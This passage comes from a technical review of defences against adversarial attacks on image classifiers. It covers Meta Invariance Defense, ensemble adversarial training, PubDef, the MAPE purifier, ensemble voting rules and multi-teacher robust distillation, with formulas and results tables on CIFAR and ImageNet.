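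Changing the surrogate's architecture had a larger effect. MID's accuracy under black-box AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 52.0% with a ResNet-18 surrogate, 43.6% with a ResNet-50 and 23.6% with a DenseNet-169. Adversarial training's accuracy also fell, from 21.2% with the ResNet-18 to 7.1% with the DenseNet-169, so the DenseNet attacks may be stronger. Even so, a feature that stays the same across attacks built on one model need not stay the same when the attacker uses another. A developer who wants protection from transfer attacks would need to vary both the surrogate and the attack during training.

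As with ARN, an attacker with the weights could run PGD on the whole defence. The paper reports no result that clearly comes from such an adaptive test.

Zhang and colleagues filtered CIFAR-10 images to keep only low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and colours. With very little detail, an undefended network did about equally well on clean and attacked images. As finer detail returned, the network's accuracy rose on clean images but fell on attacked ones, whereas MID's accuracy rose on both. They infer that the attack-invariant features lie mainly in the low frequencies. This suggests another way to attack the defence, which is to concentrate the perturbation in those frequencies.

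### How unfamiliar the unseen attacks were

*Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks* (2024), a survey, argues that an unseen attack should work on a principle as different as possible from those of the training attacks. Several of MID's unseen attacks don't meet this standard. FGSM and BIM are closely related to PGD, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks are refinements of PGD.

Work on detecting attacks confirms how similar gradient-based attacks are. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained only on FGSM images reached an average accuracy of 99.8% on other gradient-based attacks, such as BIM and PGD. Its macro-F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, averaged 99.3% on the gradient-based attacks but was 84.4% on TIPIM, a more distinctive attack.

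MID's results show how narrowly it can generalise. When Zhang and colleagues removed the targeted attacks from the pool and kept the untargeted ones, accuracy under targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.5% to 25.0%, although targeted and untargeted PGD differ only in their goal. On MNIST, the same change lowered accuracy by less than one point.

MID was also tested against some attacks that work quite differently. On CIFAR-10, it kept 16.3% accuracy against AdvDrop, which removes information from an image instead of adding noise, compared with 12.6% for adversarial training. Against an attack that moves pixels, the figures were 50.4% and 47.5%. These gains are smaller than those of REx on recoloured and pixel-shifted images, although the two papers used different baselines and budgets.

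Adding FGSM and BIM to the attack pool raised MID's CIFAR-10 accuracy against AutoAttack only slightly, from 53.3% to 54.0%, and lowered its clean accuracy from 64.5% to 58.4%.

### Adapting to attacks as they appear

Some later methods assume that the defender will eventually obtain examples of a new attack. *MAD* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark built from 30 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its baseline, Meta-AT, uses meta-learning to prepare a model for fine-tuning on a few examples of an attack it hasn't met. A journal version, *MAD* (2026), adds Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues report a best score of 92.98% on their own combined measure of several aspects of a defence, with clean accuracy falling by at most 6.24 points. But they generated all the attacked images on an undefended ResNet-18, so the benchmark doesn't test attacks adapted to the fine-tuned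 model.

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. Before deployment, meta-learning on clean and attacked signals prepares the network for unseen attacks. After deployment, a small number of labelled signals helps it adjust to new noise and channel conditions, a domain shift that occurs even without an attack.

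Fine-tuning on a new attack can undo earlier protection. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, show that the gap between a model's robustness to two attacks has an upper bound that depends on how far each attack moves the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each label. A simple version of the argument uses the fact that cross-entropy loss can change by at most √2 times the distance the logits move. If $z$ is the vector of logits for a clean image, and $z_a$ and $z_b$ are those after attacks $a$ and $b$, then

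$$|\ell_a - \ell_b| \le \sqrt{2}\,\big(\|z_a - z\|_2 + \|z_b - z\|_2\big)$$

Penalising these distances therefore limits the gap that REx penalises directly. Dai and colleagues add such a penalty during both initial training and fine-tuning. The penalty improved robust accuracy in experiments on three image datasets with more than 100 attack combinations, and added little training time.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) handles conflicts between attacks by training a separate copy of the network for each task, such as clean images, L∞ attacks and L2 attacks, rather than looking for weights at which the gradients agree. A global model keeps a running average of the copies' weights, and after an initial period, this average regularly replaces each copy's weights. Each copy can therefore specialise between replacements without drifting too far from the others. The developer still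 has to choose the attack types in advance.

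## Training one model on perturbations made against several others

The accuracy of Meta Invariance Defense depended heavily on which surrogate the attacker used. A developer can try to reduce this dependence by generating the training perturbations against several networks, called source models. The developer needs the source models only during training and deploys a single classifier.

### Why single-step training can fail

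Tramèr and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 to fix a fault in single-step adversarial training. Multi-step attacks then took too much compute for training on ImageNet, so earlier researchers had used Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. A single-step attack uses the gradient at the original image and relies on the loss changing at that rate across the whole perturbation budget. Training can therefore reduce the loss on attacked images either by making the model robust or by making the loss curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there poorly predicts how the loss changes. In the second case, which is a form of gradient masking, the attack produces only weak perturbations.

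Tramèr and colleagues found it in an Inception v3 network trained on Step-LL. Step-LL produced 19% of the loss that an iterated attack did on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, so the loss had not simply become flat.

They then added a small random step before the gradient step, to move the image out of the sharply curved region. This raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, more than the 58.3% caused by an attack that took two gradient steps. Perturbations built on the trained network also transferred less well to undefended networks, as one would expect if training had made the perturbations weaker.

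### Taking perturbations from fixed networks

The fault arises because the same weights determine both how the model classifies attacked images and how strong those attacks are. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the perturbations come from other trained networks whose weights stay fixed. Changing the model's weights doesn't weaken these perturbations, so training can lower the loss on them only by making the model classify them correctly.

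Half the images in each batch carry a Step-LL perturbation, computed from either the model in training or a fixed network, depending on the batch. The developer can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, so each batch takes less computation than in standard single-step training. But training took more epochs to converge, with Inception v3 needing 280 compared with 187.

Tramèr and colleagues also adapted a bound from domain adaptation. Let $\hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{train})$ be the loss of model $h$ on the training perturbations, and $R(h, \mathcal{A}^*)$ its expected loss under a future attack. With high probability,

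$$R(h,\mathcal{A}^*) \le \hat{R}(h,\mathcal{A}_{train}) + \mathrm{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{train},\mathcal{A}^*) + r_N$$

where $r_N$ shrinks as the number of training images $N$ grows. The discrepancy, disc, is small when the training attacks and the future attack rank models similarly by robustness. The bound promises little against an attack much stronger than those used in training, because the discrepancy may then be large.

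The ImageNet test of the method used 20 transfer attacks built on networks that were not used in training. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/256, and the table gives percentage error.

| Network | Source of training perturbations | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
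| Inception v3 | Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | None | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Itself and two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Training Inception v3 on perturbations made against two fixed networks, as well as against itself, lowered its worst error on transferred attacks by 6.8 points. Adding a third network lowered that error by only another 0.6 points and made the model much weaker against single-step attacks computed on the model itself, which now supplied a smaller share of the training perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from computing attacks on networks other than the one being trained, and little from the diversity of those attacks. The method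 did not improve white-box robustness to multi-step attacks.

The MNIST experiments used four small architectures and 12 attacks with a budget of 0.3. For one architecture, average error was 7.7% with standard single-step training, 5.2% when training added perturbations made against one fixed network, and 4.3% with three fixed networks. For another, adding one fixed network with the same architecture raised average error from 23.5% to 28.0%, but using three different networks lowered it to 15.6%. These tests are easier than the ImageNet ones because the attacks came from newly trained copies of the four architectures, three of which the fixed networks already covered.

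The Inception-ResNet v2 model also ranked first of 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 defence competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% across the submitted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most entries in the final round built on it. But the competition ranked defences by average accuracy, which could hide serious weaknesses. The overall winner, a denoiser, fell to 11.8% accuracy under some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy stayed at or above 53.6%. It randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released model.

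### Stronger transfer attacks

In the 2017 tests, single-step attacks transferred best, and attacking three held-out networks together was no more effective than attacking them separately. Better attack algorithms soon changed these results. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best transfer attack, which exploited the skip connections in residual networks, reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22% at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

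The note adds that multi-step adversarial training, by then feasible on ImageNet, had superseded the paper's results. It also cites evidence that single-step training with a random first step can produce models about as robust as multi-step training does, if the developer tunes the step size and stops early. Developers can therefore avoid the fault in single-step training without using external networks.

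*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports success rates of 92.8% to 98.5% on adversarially trained models, including all three ImageNet models that Tramèr and colleagues trained using fixed networks. Its ensemble attacks include Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2 among their surrogates, and the defended models were trained on perturbations from these same architectures. Training on perturbations from a source model therefore gives limited protection if an attacker later uses a much better algorithm on that model.

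### PubDef and attackers who use public models

*PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence designed for a narrower threat. The attacker can download any public model trained for the same task, run a known attack algorithm on it, and submit the adversarial images to the target. The attacker can't train or fine-tune a surrogate or run a query-based attack, and doesn't know the target's weights or training data.

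A summary of *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023) acknowledges that this attacker is weaker than the usual ones. It argues that such attacks require the fewest resources and will probably be the most common, and that secrecy and query limits can't stop them.

They treat the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses a pair consisting of a source model and an attack algorithm. The developer could train a separate model against each pair and choose among these models at random. In an example with four source models and PGD, the best such strategy gives an average accuracy of 73.0%. A single model trained against all four pairs did much better, with accuracies from 90.4% to 96.3%. PubDef therefore trains one model by minimising

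$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x_i),y)\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is the image after attack by pair $i$ and $\pi_i$ is that pair's weight. On CIFAR-10, picking one pair at random in each training iteration was enough. On ImageNet, giving more weight to pairs with higher recent losses raised accuracy under the worst attack from 58.6% to 63.0%.

For each dataset, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models and combined them with 11 attack algorithms, making 264 pairs. Their defence, PubDef, trains on only three or four of these pairs, all using PGD. To choose the source models, they grouped the public models by training method: normal, adversarial with an L∞ budget, adversarial with an L2 budget, or training for robustness to corruptions such as blur. They took the most robust model from each of the last three groups and an arbitrary one from the first, then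 tested the defence against attacks from every public model. If another model in a group produced much more damaging attacks than the chosen one, they swapped it in and retrained. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had no suitable public models trained with L2 budgets, so PubDef used only three source models for those datasets.

The next table compares PubDef with the best public adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Accuracies under attack are percentages, measured against the most damaging pair in each category.

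| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 96.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Clean, adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Clean, PubDef | 96.1 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| All pairs, adversarial training | 68.8 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Seen source and algorithm, PubDef | 90.3 | 52.6 | 70.6 |
| Unseen source, seen algorithm, PubDef | 90.3 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Seen source, unseen algorithm, PubDef | 90.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
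| Unseen source and algorithm, PubDef | 88.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |

The undefended models had 0.0% accuracy under the worst attack. PubDef kept most of its accuracy on unseen pairs, although these far outnumber the seen ones and so give the attacker many more options. On ImageNet, an unseen algorithm lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and an unseen source by only 2.0. The researchers had used attacks from the unseen sources to check their choice of training sources, and made one swap on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet as a result, so the unseen sources were not wholly independent of training.

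PubDef's lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may be overstated. On both datasets, the models used to generate the attacks appear to include the adversarially trained baseline. If the researchers didn't exclude it when testing the baseline, the baseline faced a white-box attack that PubDef didn't face. The CIFAR-10 baseline is not among the models used to generate attacks, so PubDef's 19.8-point lead there is more reliable.

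PubDef also takes less computation to train, because the developer can generate all the attacked images once, before training. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef take about as long as 26 epochs of adversarial training.

The defence fails against attackers outside its threat model. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, a score-based attack with 1,000 queries leaves it with 8.8% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for an adversarially trained model. The researchers also note that a well-funded attacker could collect data and train a private surrogate.

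### Removing perturbations from several sources

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, leave the classifier unchanged and place a network in front of it, as Zhou and colleagues did with ARN. This network, $\mathcal{E}$, estimates the perturbation in an image $x'$ and subtracts it. A pre-trained classifier $C$ with fixed weights then labels the result, and training adjusts only $\mathcal{E}$:

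$$\min_{\mathcal{E}}\ L\big(C(x' - \mathcal{E}(x')),\, y\big)$$

The training set mixes clean and attacked images. The attacks use PGD and a variant that randomly transforms the image at each step, with budgets from 4/255 to 12/255.

If all the perturbations come from one classifier, $\mathcal{E}$ may learn to remove only those typical of it. MAPE therefore uses ten convolutional networks and switches between them after every batch. The current network both generates the perturbations and classifies the cleaned images. If network $i$ supplied the last batch, the probability of choosing network $j$ next is proportional to

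$$\ln(W_{ij}+1)\,(1-u_j)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two networks' output scores, which measures how much one set of scores would have to shift to match the other, and $u_j$ is the share of earlier batches that came from network $j$. The first factor favours a network whose outputs differ from those of the last one, and the second prevents overuse of the most distinctive networks. Suppose one candidate is at distance 3 and another at distance 1. The first factor alone makes the more distant one twice as likely to be chosen. If it has already supplied 40% of the batches and the other 10%, the two factors together make it 1.33 times as likely.

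Liu and colleagues tested the parts of MAPE on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with ResNet-34 as the classifier. They generated the attacks on ShuffleNet-V2, a convolutional network outside the pool of ten. Averaged over four attack algorithms, accuracy was 64.4% with ResNet-34 as the only source of training perturbations, 67.4% with random choices from the pool and 69.9% with MAPE's schedule. The different sources may not explain the whole gain, because MAPE, unlike the single-source version, also varies the budget and attack algorithm.

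The next table shows results for four algorithms that MAPE did not train on, at a budget of 8/255. LDT, like HGD, is an earlier defence that alters the image before classification. Accuracy under attack is given as a percentage, averaged over the four algorithms.

| Defence | Clean | ResNet-34 surrogate | ShuffleNet-V2 surrogate | ResNet-V2-50 surrogate | ViT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
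| None | 76.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 35.8 |
| Adversarial training | 58.4 | 61.2 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 56.6 |
| HGD | 72.4 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| LDT | 73.8 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 68.0 | 61.7 |
| MAPE | 74.9 | 71.1 | 69.5 | 72.7 | 65.0 |

MAPE did almost as well against attacks from the unfamiliar convolutional surrogates as against those from ResNet-34, and slightly better against those from ResNet-V2-50. It was weaker against attacks from the transformer ViT, even though these did far less damage to the undefended classifier. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training on convolutional networks only. Results for the other defences support their explanation. HGD and LDT also had their lowest accuracy against ViT attacks, but adversarial training did about as well against ViT attacks as against ShuffleNet-V2 attacks. Liu and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly by adding a transformer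 to MAPE's pool.

MAPE still had the highest accuracy against ViT attacks, largely because its clean accuracy was much higher. It lost about ten points to these attacks, while adversarial training lost less than two.

The trained network also works with other classifiers. When Liu and colleagues placed it in front of a ViT classifier without retraining, accuracy under ShuffleNet-V2 attacks was between 85.5% and 86.5%, compared with 50.9% to 69.2% without it. But an attacker who trained a similar copy of MAPE and its classifier as a surrogate could cut accuracy to between 51.3% and 63.6%. An attacker with the real weights could use iterated attacks to cut accuracy to 2.3% or less, compared with about 16% for adversarial training.

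Defences of this kind can also do much worse against stronger transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues benchmarked attacks at a budget of 16/255, and the momentum attack generated on four convolutional surrogates succeeded against HGD on 63.0% of images and against NRP, another purifier, on 93.8%. They recommend testing attacks against convolutional networks, transformers and a range of defences. Liu and colleagues varied the budget on CIFAR-10 and found that MAPE's accuracy fell significantly only above 16/255, but they generated those attacks on a single ShuffleNet-V2.

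### Number or variety of source models

Variety matters more than number in the PubDef experiments. On CIFAR-10, using 8, 12 or 24 source models instead of four raised accuracy under the worst attack by only about one point, and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Removing a group made a much larger difference:

| Source models used in training | Clean | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 96.1 | 88.6 |
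| No normally trained model | 95.4 | 83.4 |
| No L∞-trained model | 95.3 | 80.6 |
| No L2-trained model | 95.0 | 60.1 |
| No corruption-robust model | 94.9 | 56.9 |

Removing a group also leaves only three source models, so Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the test with an extra model from one of the remaining groups. The pattern was the same, although the loss from omitting corruption-robust models was noticeably smaller.

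The choice within each group matters too. Picking a random model from each group gave an average accuracy of 77.3% under the worst attack, 11 points below the deliberate choice. Picking models at random without regard to group gave 62.9%, which is worse than adversarial training.

Training on perturbations made against some source models also protects against attacks from other groups. Perturbations made against a single L2-trained model gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from the L∞ group, but those made against an L∞-trained model gave little protection against attacks from the L2 group. A single corruption-robust source also gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from normally trained models. Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust networks share features with many ordinary ones, which may help explain this protection. Perturbations that alter widely shared features could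 prepare a model for attacks from many surrogates.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest instead that transfer attacks occupy only a small part of the space of possible perturbations, so a few examples are enough to learn it. Perturbations built on L2-trained models were fairly similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24. But the average was only 0.04 for normally trained models, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why PubDef works against unfamiliar models trained that way.

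Research on attacks also supports grouping source models by how they were trained. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that defended surrogates produce more effective attacks on defended targets, on average, and undefended surrogates on undefended targets. A developer who trains only against undefended models therefore leaves out surrogates that may produce stronger attacks on the finished, defended model.

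It is less clear how much architectural variety matters. MAPE's pool of ten convolutional networks didn't fully protect against ViT attacks. PubDef trained on at most four models for CIFAR-10 but kept at least 88.6% accuracy against all 24 sources, including several transformers. The lack of robustly trained models in MAPE's pool may have mattered more than the lack of transformers, although the two studies used different classifiers and attacks. Developers of convolutional networks still can't assume that transformer surrogates are harmless, because *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that attacks built on ViT succeeded against Inception v3 far more often than attacks built on Inception v3 succeeded against ViT.

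*RAPID* (2026) reports a similar result outside classification. It alters the images that a text-to-image service produces so that rivals can't easily use them to train a copy of the service's model. Protection trained against one surrogate model transferred poorly to distant model families, but training against several surrogates covered a much broader range.

The choice of attack algorithm can matter as much as the choice of source models. On ImageNet, PubDef lost more accuracy to unseen attack algorithms than to unseen source models, and ensemble adversarial training became much less protective as transfer algorithms improved. PubDef trained only on PGD, so its results don't show whether adding newer algorithms to training would close this gap.

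## Using the output distributions of several models

PubDef and MAPE make training perturbations against other networks, which requires access to those networks' weights. Output distributions are easier to obtain, because many models that hide their weights still return a probability for each label. These probabilities are more informative than the top label alone. If a model gives an image 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", a small change to the image could probably alter its answer, whereas 0.99 for "cat" suggests that a larger change would be needed. A defender can combine several models' outputs at test time or train one student model to reproduce them. A defender can also use outputs to build a protected copy of a model whose weights are secret.

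### Averages, votes and medians

Suppose an attacker perturbs an image in a two-class problem, and three models assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02 to the true label. The average is 0.37, so averaging gives the wrong label. A majority vote gives the right label, two to one, and so does the median probability of 0.55. The third model's extreme confidence pulls the average below one half but doesn't change the vote or the median.

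Averaging does better than voting or taking the median when the confident model is the correct one. If three models assign the correct class probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.98, the average is 0.63, which gives the right prediction, while the vote and the median are both wrong. This could happen when a perturbation pushes two models just across their decision boundaries and barely affects the third.

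With two classes and an odd number of models, the vote and the median always agree, but they can differ when there are more classes. For example, if three models output (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), (0.05, 0.45, 0.50) and (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), each assigns its highest probability to a different class, so the vote is tied, but the second class has the highest median.

Some ensembles average logits instead of probabilities. This gives a confident model more influence, because a probability can't fall below 0 but a logit has no lower limit. Suppose there are two classes, and three models give the correct one probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.02. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.51, so the correct class narrowly wins, but averaging the logits and converting back gives 0.36, so it loses. Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless prefer logits in *E-SMAD*, because logits preserve how strongly each model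 favours a class. *ATHENA* (2020), which combines many weak defences, includes a voting method that counts each model's two most probable labels, since the correct label may still rank second when a model is fooled.

*Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) studies a related problem in which some of the experts are malicious. Averaging worked well when few experts were malicious, and even beat the paper's own rule, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of malicious experts grew. Majority voting lost much less accuracy.

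*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote withstands every perturbation within the budget if more than half the models always keep the right label. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the vote also stays correct when different perturbations fool different models, as long as no single perturbation fools a majority.

No rule for combining outputs helps much when one perturbation fools nearly every member. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) combined ten individually brittle models by mean and by median. Both ensembles were more robust than a single model at every budget tested, but both fell to about 0% accuracy at 8/255. A weak member can also make an ensemble perform worse. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) reports clear gains from combining equally good models, but an ensemble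 of unequal models sometimes did worse than its best member.

### Voting among robust models

In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues compared summed logits with majority votes on CIFAR-10. Their ensembles combined adversarially trained networks, including ones trained with PGD (Mądry and colleagues' method), TRADES and MART. Individually, these three kept 46.9%, 54.1% and 54.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy of ensembles of three networks.

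| Members | Summed logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 56.4 | 54.9 |
| One each of PGD, TRADES and MART | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| Best of those tested from five similarly robust defences | 57.9 | 59.2 |

The mixed ensemble did badly with summed logits because of its weakest member. On images perturbed to attack the sum, TRADES and MART had accuracies of 65.5% and 66.8%, but the PGD network had only 48.8% and was confident enough in its errors to outweigh the other two, as in the 0.55, 0.55, 0.02 example. With three TRADES networks, no member was much weaker than the others, and the sum did better than the vote.

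However, the two columns come from different attacks. A sum of logits has a gradient, so AutoAttack works on it directly, but a vote changes only when a member switches label, so it has no useful gradient. Devvrit and colleagues therefore had to design attacks for the vote. At each step, their strongest attack targets the model that gives the true label the lowest probability among those still answering correctly. It cut the mixed ensemble's accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 65.2% under the usual method, which attacks the summed logits and tests the resulting inputs on the vote. Because the choice of attack changed accuracy by eight points, a better attack might remove the vote's lead of about five points.

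The best vote combined three networks and reached 59.8%, only 2.2 points above the 57.6% that one of them reached alone.

### Distilling several teachers into one student

Distillation moves the cost of an ensemble from deployment to training. The student learns to give a perturbed image the probabilities that the teachers, on average, give the clean one. With $M$ teachers whose output distributions are $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the student's weights θ solve

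$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big], \qquad \bar p(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(x)$$

A developer could instead match the student to each teacher separately and average the losses. The result is the same, because

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_\theta)+D, \qquad D=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m)$$

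Here $H$ is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread over many labels. $D$ measures how much the teachers disagree. It doesn't depend on the student, so it has no effect on training, and the student learns nothing about the disagreement. For example, the student learns the same thing from two teachers that give "cat" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 as from two that both give it 0.5.

A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so adversarial training with hard labels pushes the student toward certainty about every perturbed image, even an ambiguous one. A soft label of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog" shows which classes resemble each other and allows some doubt. The benefit of soft labels depends on how they are produced. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) combined distillation with adversarial training because ordinary distillation can produce students with little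 robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) compared labels from a robust teacher, labels from an ordinary teacher, and labels made by spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes. Robustness fell drastically without the robust teacher's labels.

Distilling from several teachers can work better than distilling from one, even if the teachers differ only in their random initialization. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) weighted such teachers equally and found that both clean and robust accuracy rose in most training configurations. The gain in robustness is surprising because combining the same kind of models at test time didn't seem to improve it.

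Equal weights are less suitable when teachers differ in quality or purpose. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) warns that inaccurate teachers can mislead the student, so it adapts the weights of four robust teachers during training. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) pairs an ordinary teacher for clean images with a robust one for attacked images. It reports that a weighted average of their logits works poorly as a target for both kinds of image, so it keeps the two goals separate and balances them.

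*Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (Deng, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the student a separate set of outputs for each teacher, as well as its own prediction, instead of averaging the teachers' outputs. Teachers with lower classification loss are given more weight. The teachers were adversarially trained Wide-ResNets, which are convolutional, and vision transformers. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255. Auto-PGD is the refined form of PGD used in AutoAttack.

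| Teachers | Clean | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Two Wide-ResNets | 63.6 | 20.1 |
| Two transformers | 63.8 | 21.0 |
| One of each | 65.4 | 22.9 |
| Two of each | 67.1 | 24.3 |

Mixing architectures added about two points, and doubling the number of teachers added another 1.4. The method still produced a less robust student than distillation from a single robust teacher. In a separate comparison, the single-teacher method from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* had 30.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.7% for Deng and colleagues' student. Their student had a higher average of clean and robust accuracy because its clean accuracy was nine points higher.

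*MMT-ARD* (2025) gives a bound that separates what the student gets from its teachers from what it must supply itself. A model's margin is the true label's logit minus the highest other logit, so a positive margin means a correct answer. If teacher $m$ has margin $\gamma^{(m)}(x)$ on the clean image and weight $w_m$, the student's margin on the perturbed image is at least

$$\sum_m w_m\,\gamma^{(m)}(x)-2\Delta(x)-2L_S\,\varepsilon$$

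where Δ is the mismatch between the student's logits and the teachers' weighted average, and $L_S$ limits how fast the student's logits can change with the image. Suppose three equally weighted teachers have margins of 4, 3 and −1, Δ is 0.2 and $L_S\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The bound is 2 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, so the student is right although one teacher is wrong. The bound uses the teachers' margins on clean images only. A fragile teacher with a large margin counts as much as a robust one, and the protection against perturbations comes from the student's own smoothness.

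### Why robust teachers often fail

A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) compared two public CIFAR-10 teachers using five distillation methods. The table gives averages over the five methods, as percentages except for entropy, which has a maximum of 2.30 with ten classes.

| Measure | More robust teacher | Less robust teacher |
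|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack | 66.1 | 57.7 |
| Teacher's entropy on the hardest images | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7 | 50.6 |
| Student's fall from peak to final robust accuracy | 7.2 | 0.5 |

The students of the more robust teacher might have done better without that teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, reports that TRADES without a teacher reaches 46.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

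Lee and Chung trace the failure to training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 copies of each architecture, using six methods and ten random seeds, and attacked the training images. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 images, compared with 8,979 for the smaller MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the larger WRN-34-10. Whether an image is learnable therefore depends on the network. A large teacher may use robust features that a small student can't represent.

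In a two-class problem, if the teacher gives the true label probability $q$ and the student gives it $s$, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit is $s - q$. On an image the student can't learn, $s$ starts near 0.5. If the teacher is uncertain, $q$ is also about 0.5, so the gradient is close to zero and the image barely changes the student. If $q$ is 0.99, the gradient doesn't approach zero until $s$ is also near 0.99, which the student can achieve only by memorising noise specific to that image. An attacker can then use the memorised noise to overpower the robust features the student learned.

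Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network on simplified data. Both students learn the robust feature available to them, but one student's robust error approaches zero while the other's stays at about one half or more. They also found support for this in experiments on real images. When they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and repeated ordinary adversarial training, robust test accuracy declined just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did much more harm. The student had evidently been fitting the unlearnable images as noise.

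They propose choosing teachers by their entropy on the unlearnable images, which a developer can approximate by training one reference network. Across 19 public models, this type of measure correlated above 0.9 with the student's robustness, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict it. The 2024 record-holder under AutoAttack was a bad teacher, although some other highly robust models were good ones.

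Lee and Chung tested teachers one at a time, so they don't show whether averaging several would help. Averaging raises entropy where teachers disagree. But highly robust teachers are likely to be confident and correct on many of the same images, and their average would be just as confident there. An ensemble of such teachers could therefore have the same problem as a single one.

### Soft labels among ensemble members

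Wang and Liu (2022), in *Adversarial Ensemble Training by Jointly Learning Label Dependencies and Member Models*, used soft labels without a teacher. Their method, conditional label dependency learning, is one of several that train the members of an ensemble to differ. A small network learns a vector for each class and compares it with member $i$'s representation of an image. The similarities, scaled to sum to 1, form a vector $c_i$ that shows which classes the image resembles. For instance, a handwritten 0 may resemble a 9 more than a 4. If $y$ is the hard label, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the member's soft label is

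$$s_i=\mathrm{softmax}(\gamma y+c_i)$$

Each ensemble member learns to match its own soft label. A second loss term rewards differences between members' soft labels on the wrong classes, and a third penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions.

The soft labels are close to hard labels. With ten classes and Wang and Liu's setting of γ = 4, the formula always assigns 84% to 94% of the probability to the true class and at most about 4% to any other class.

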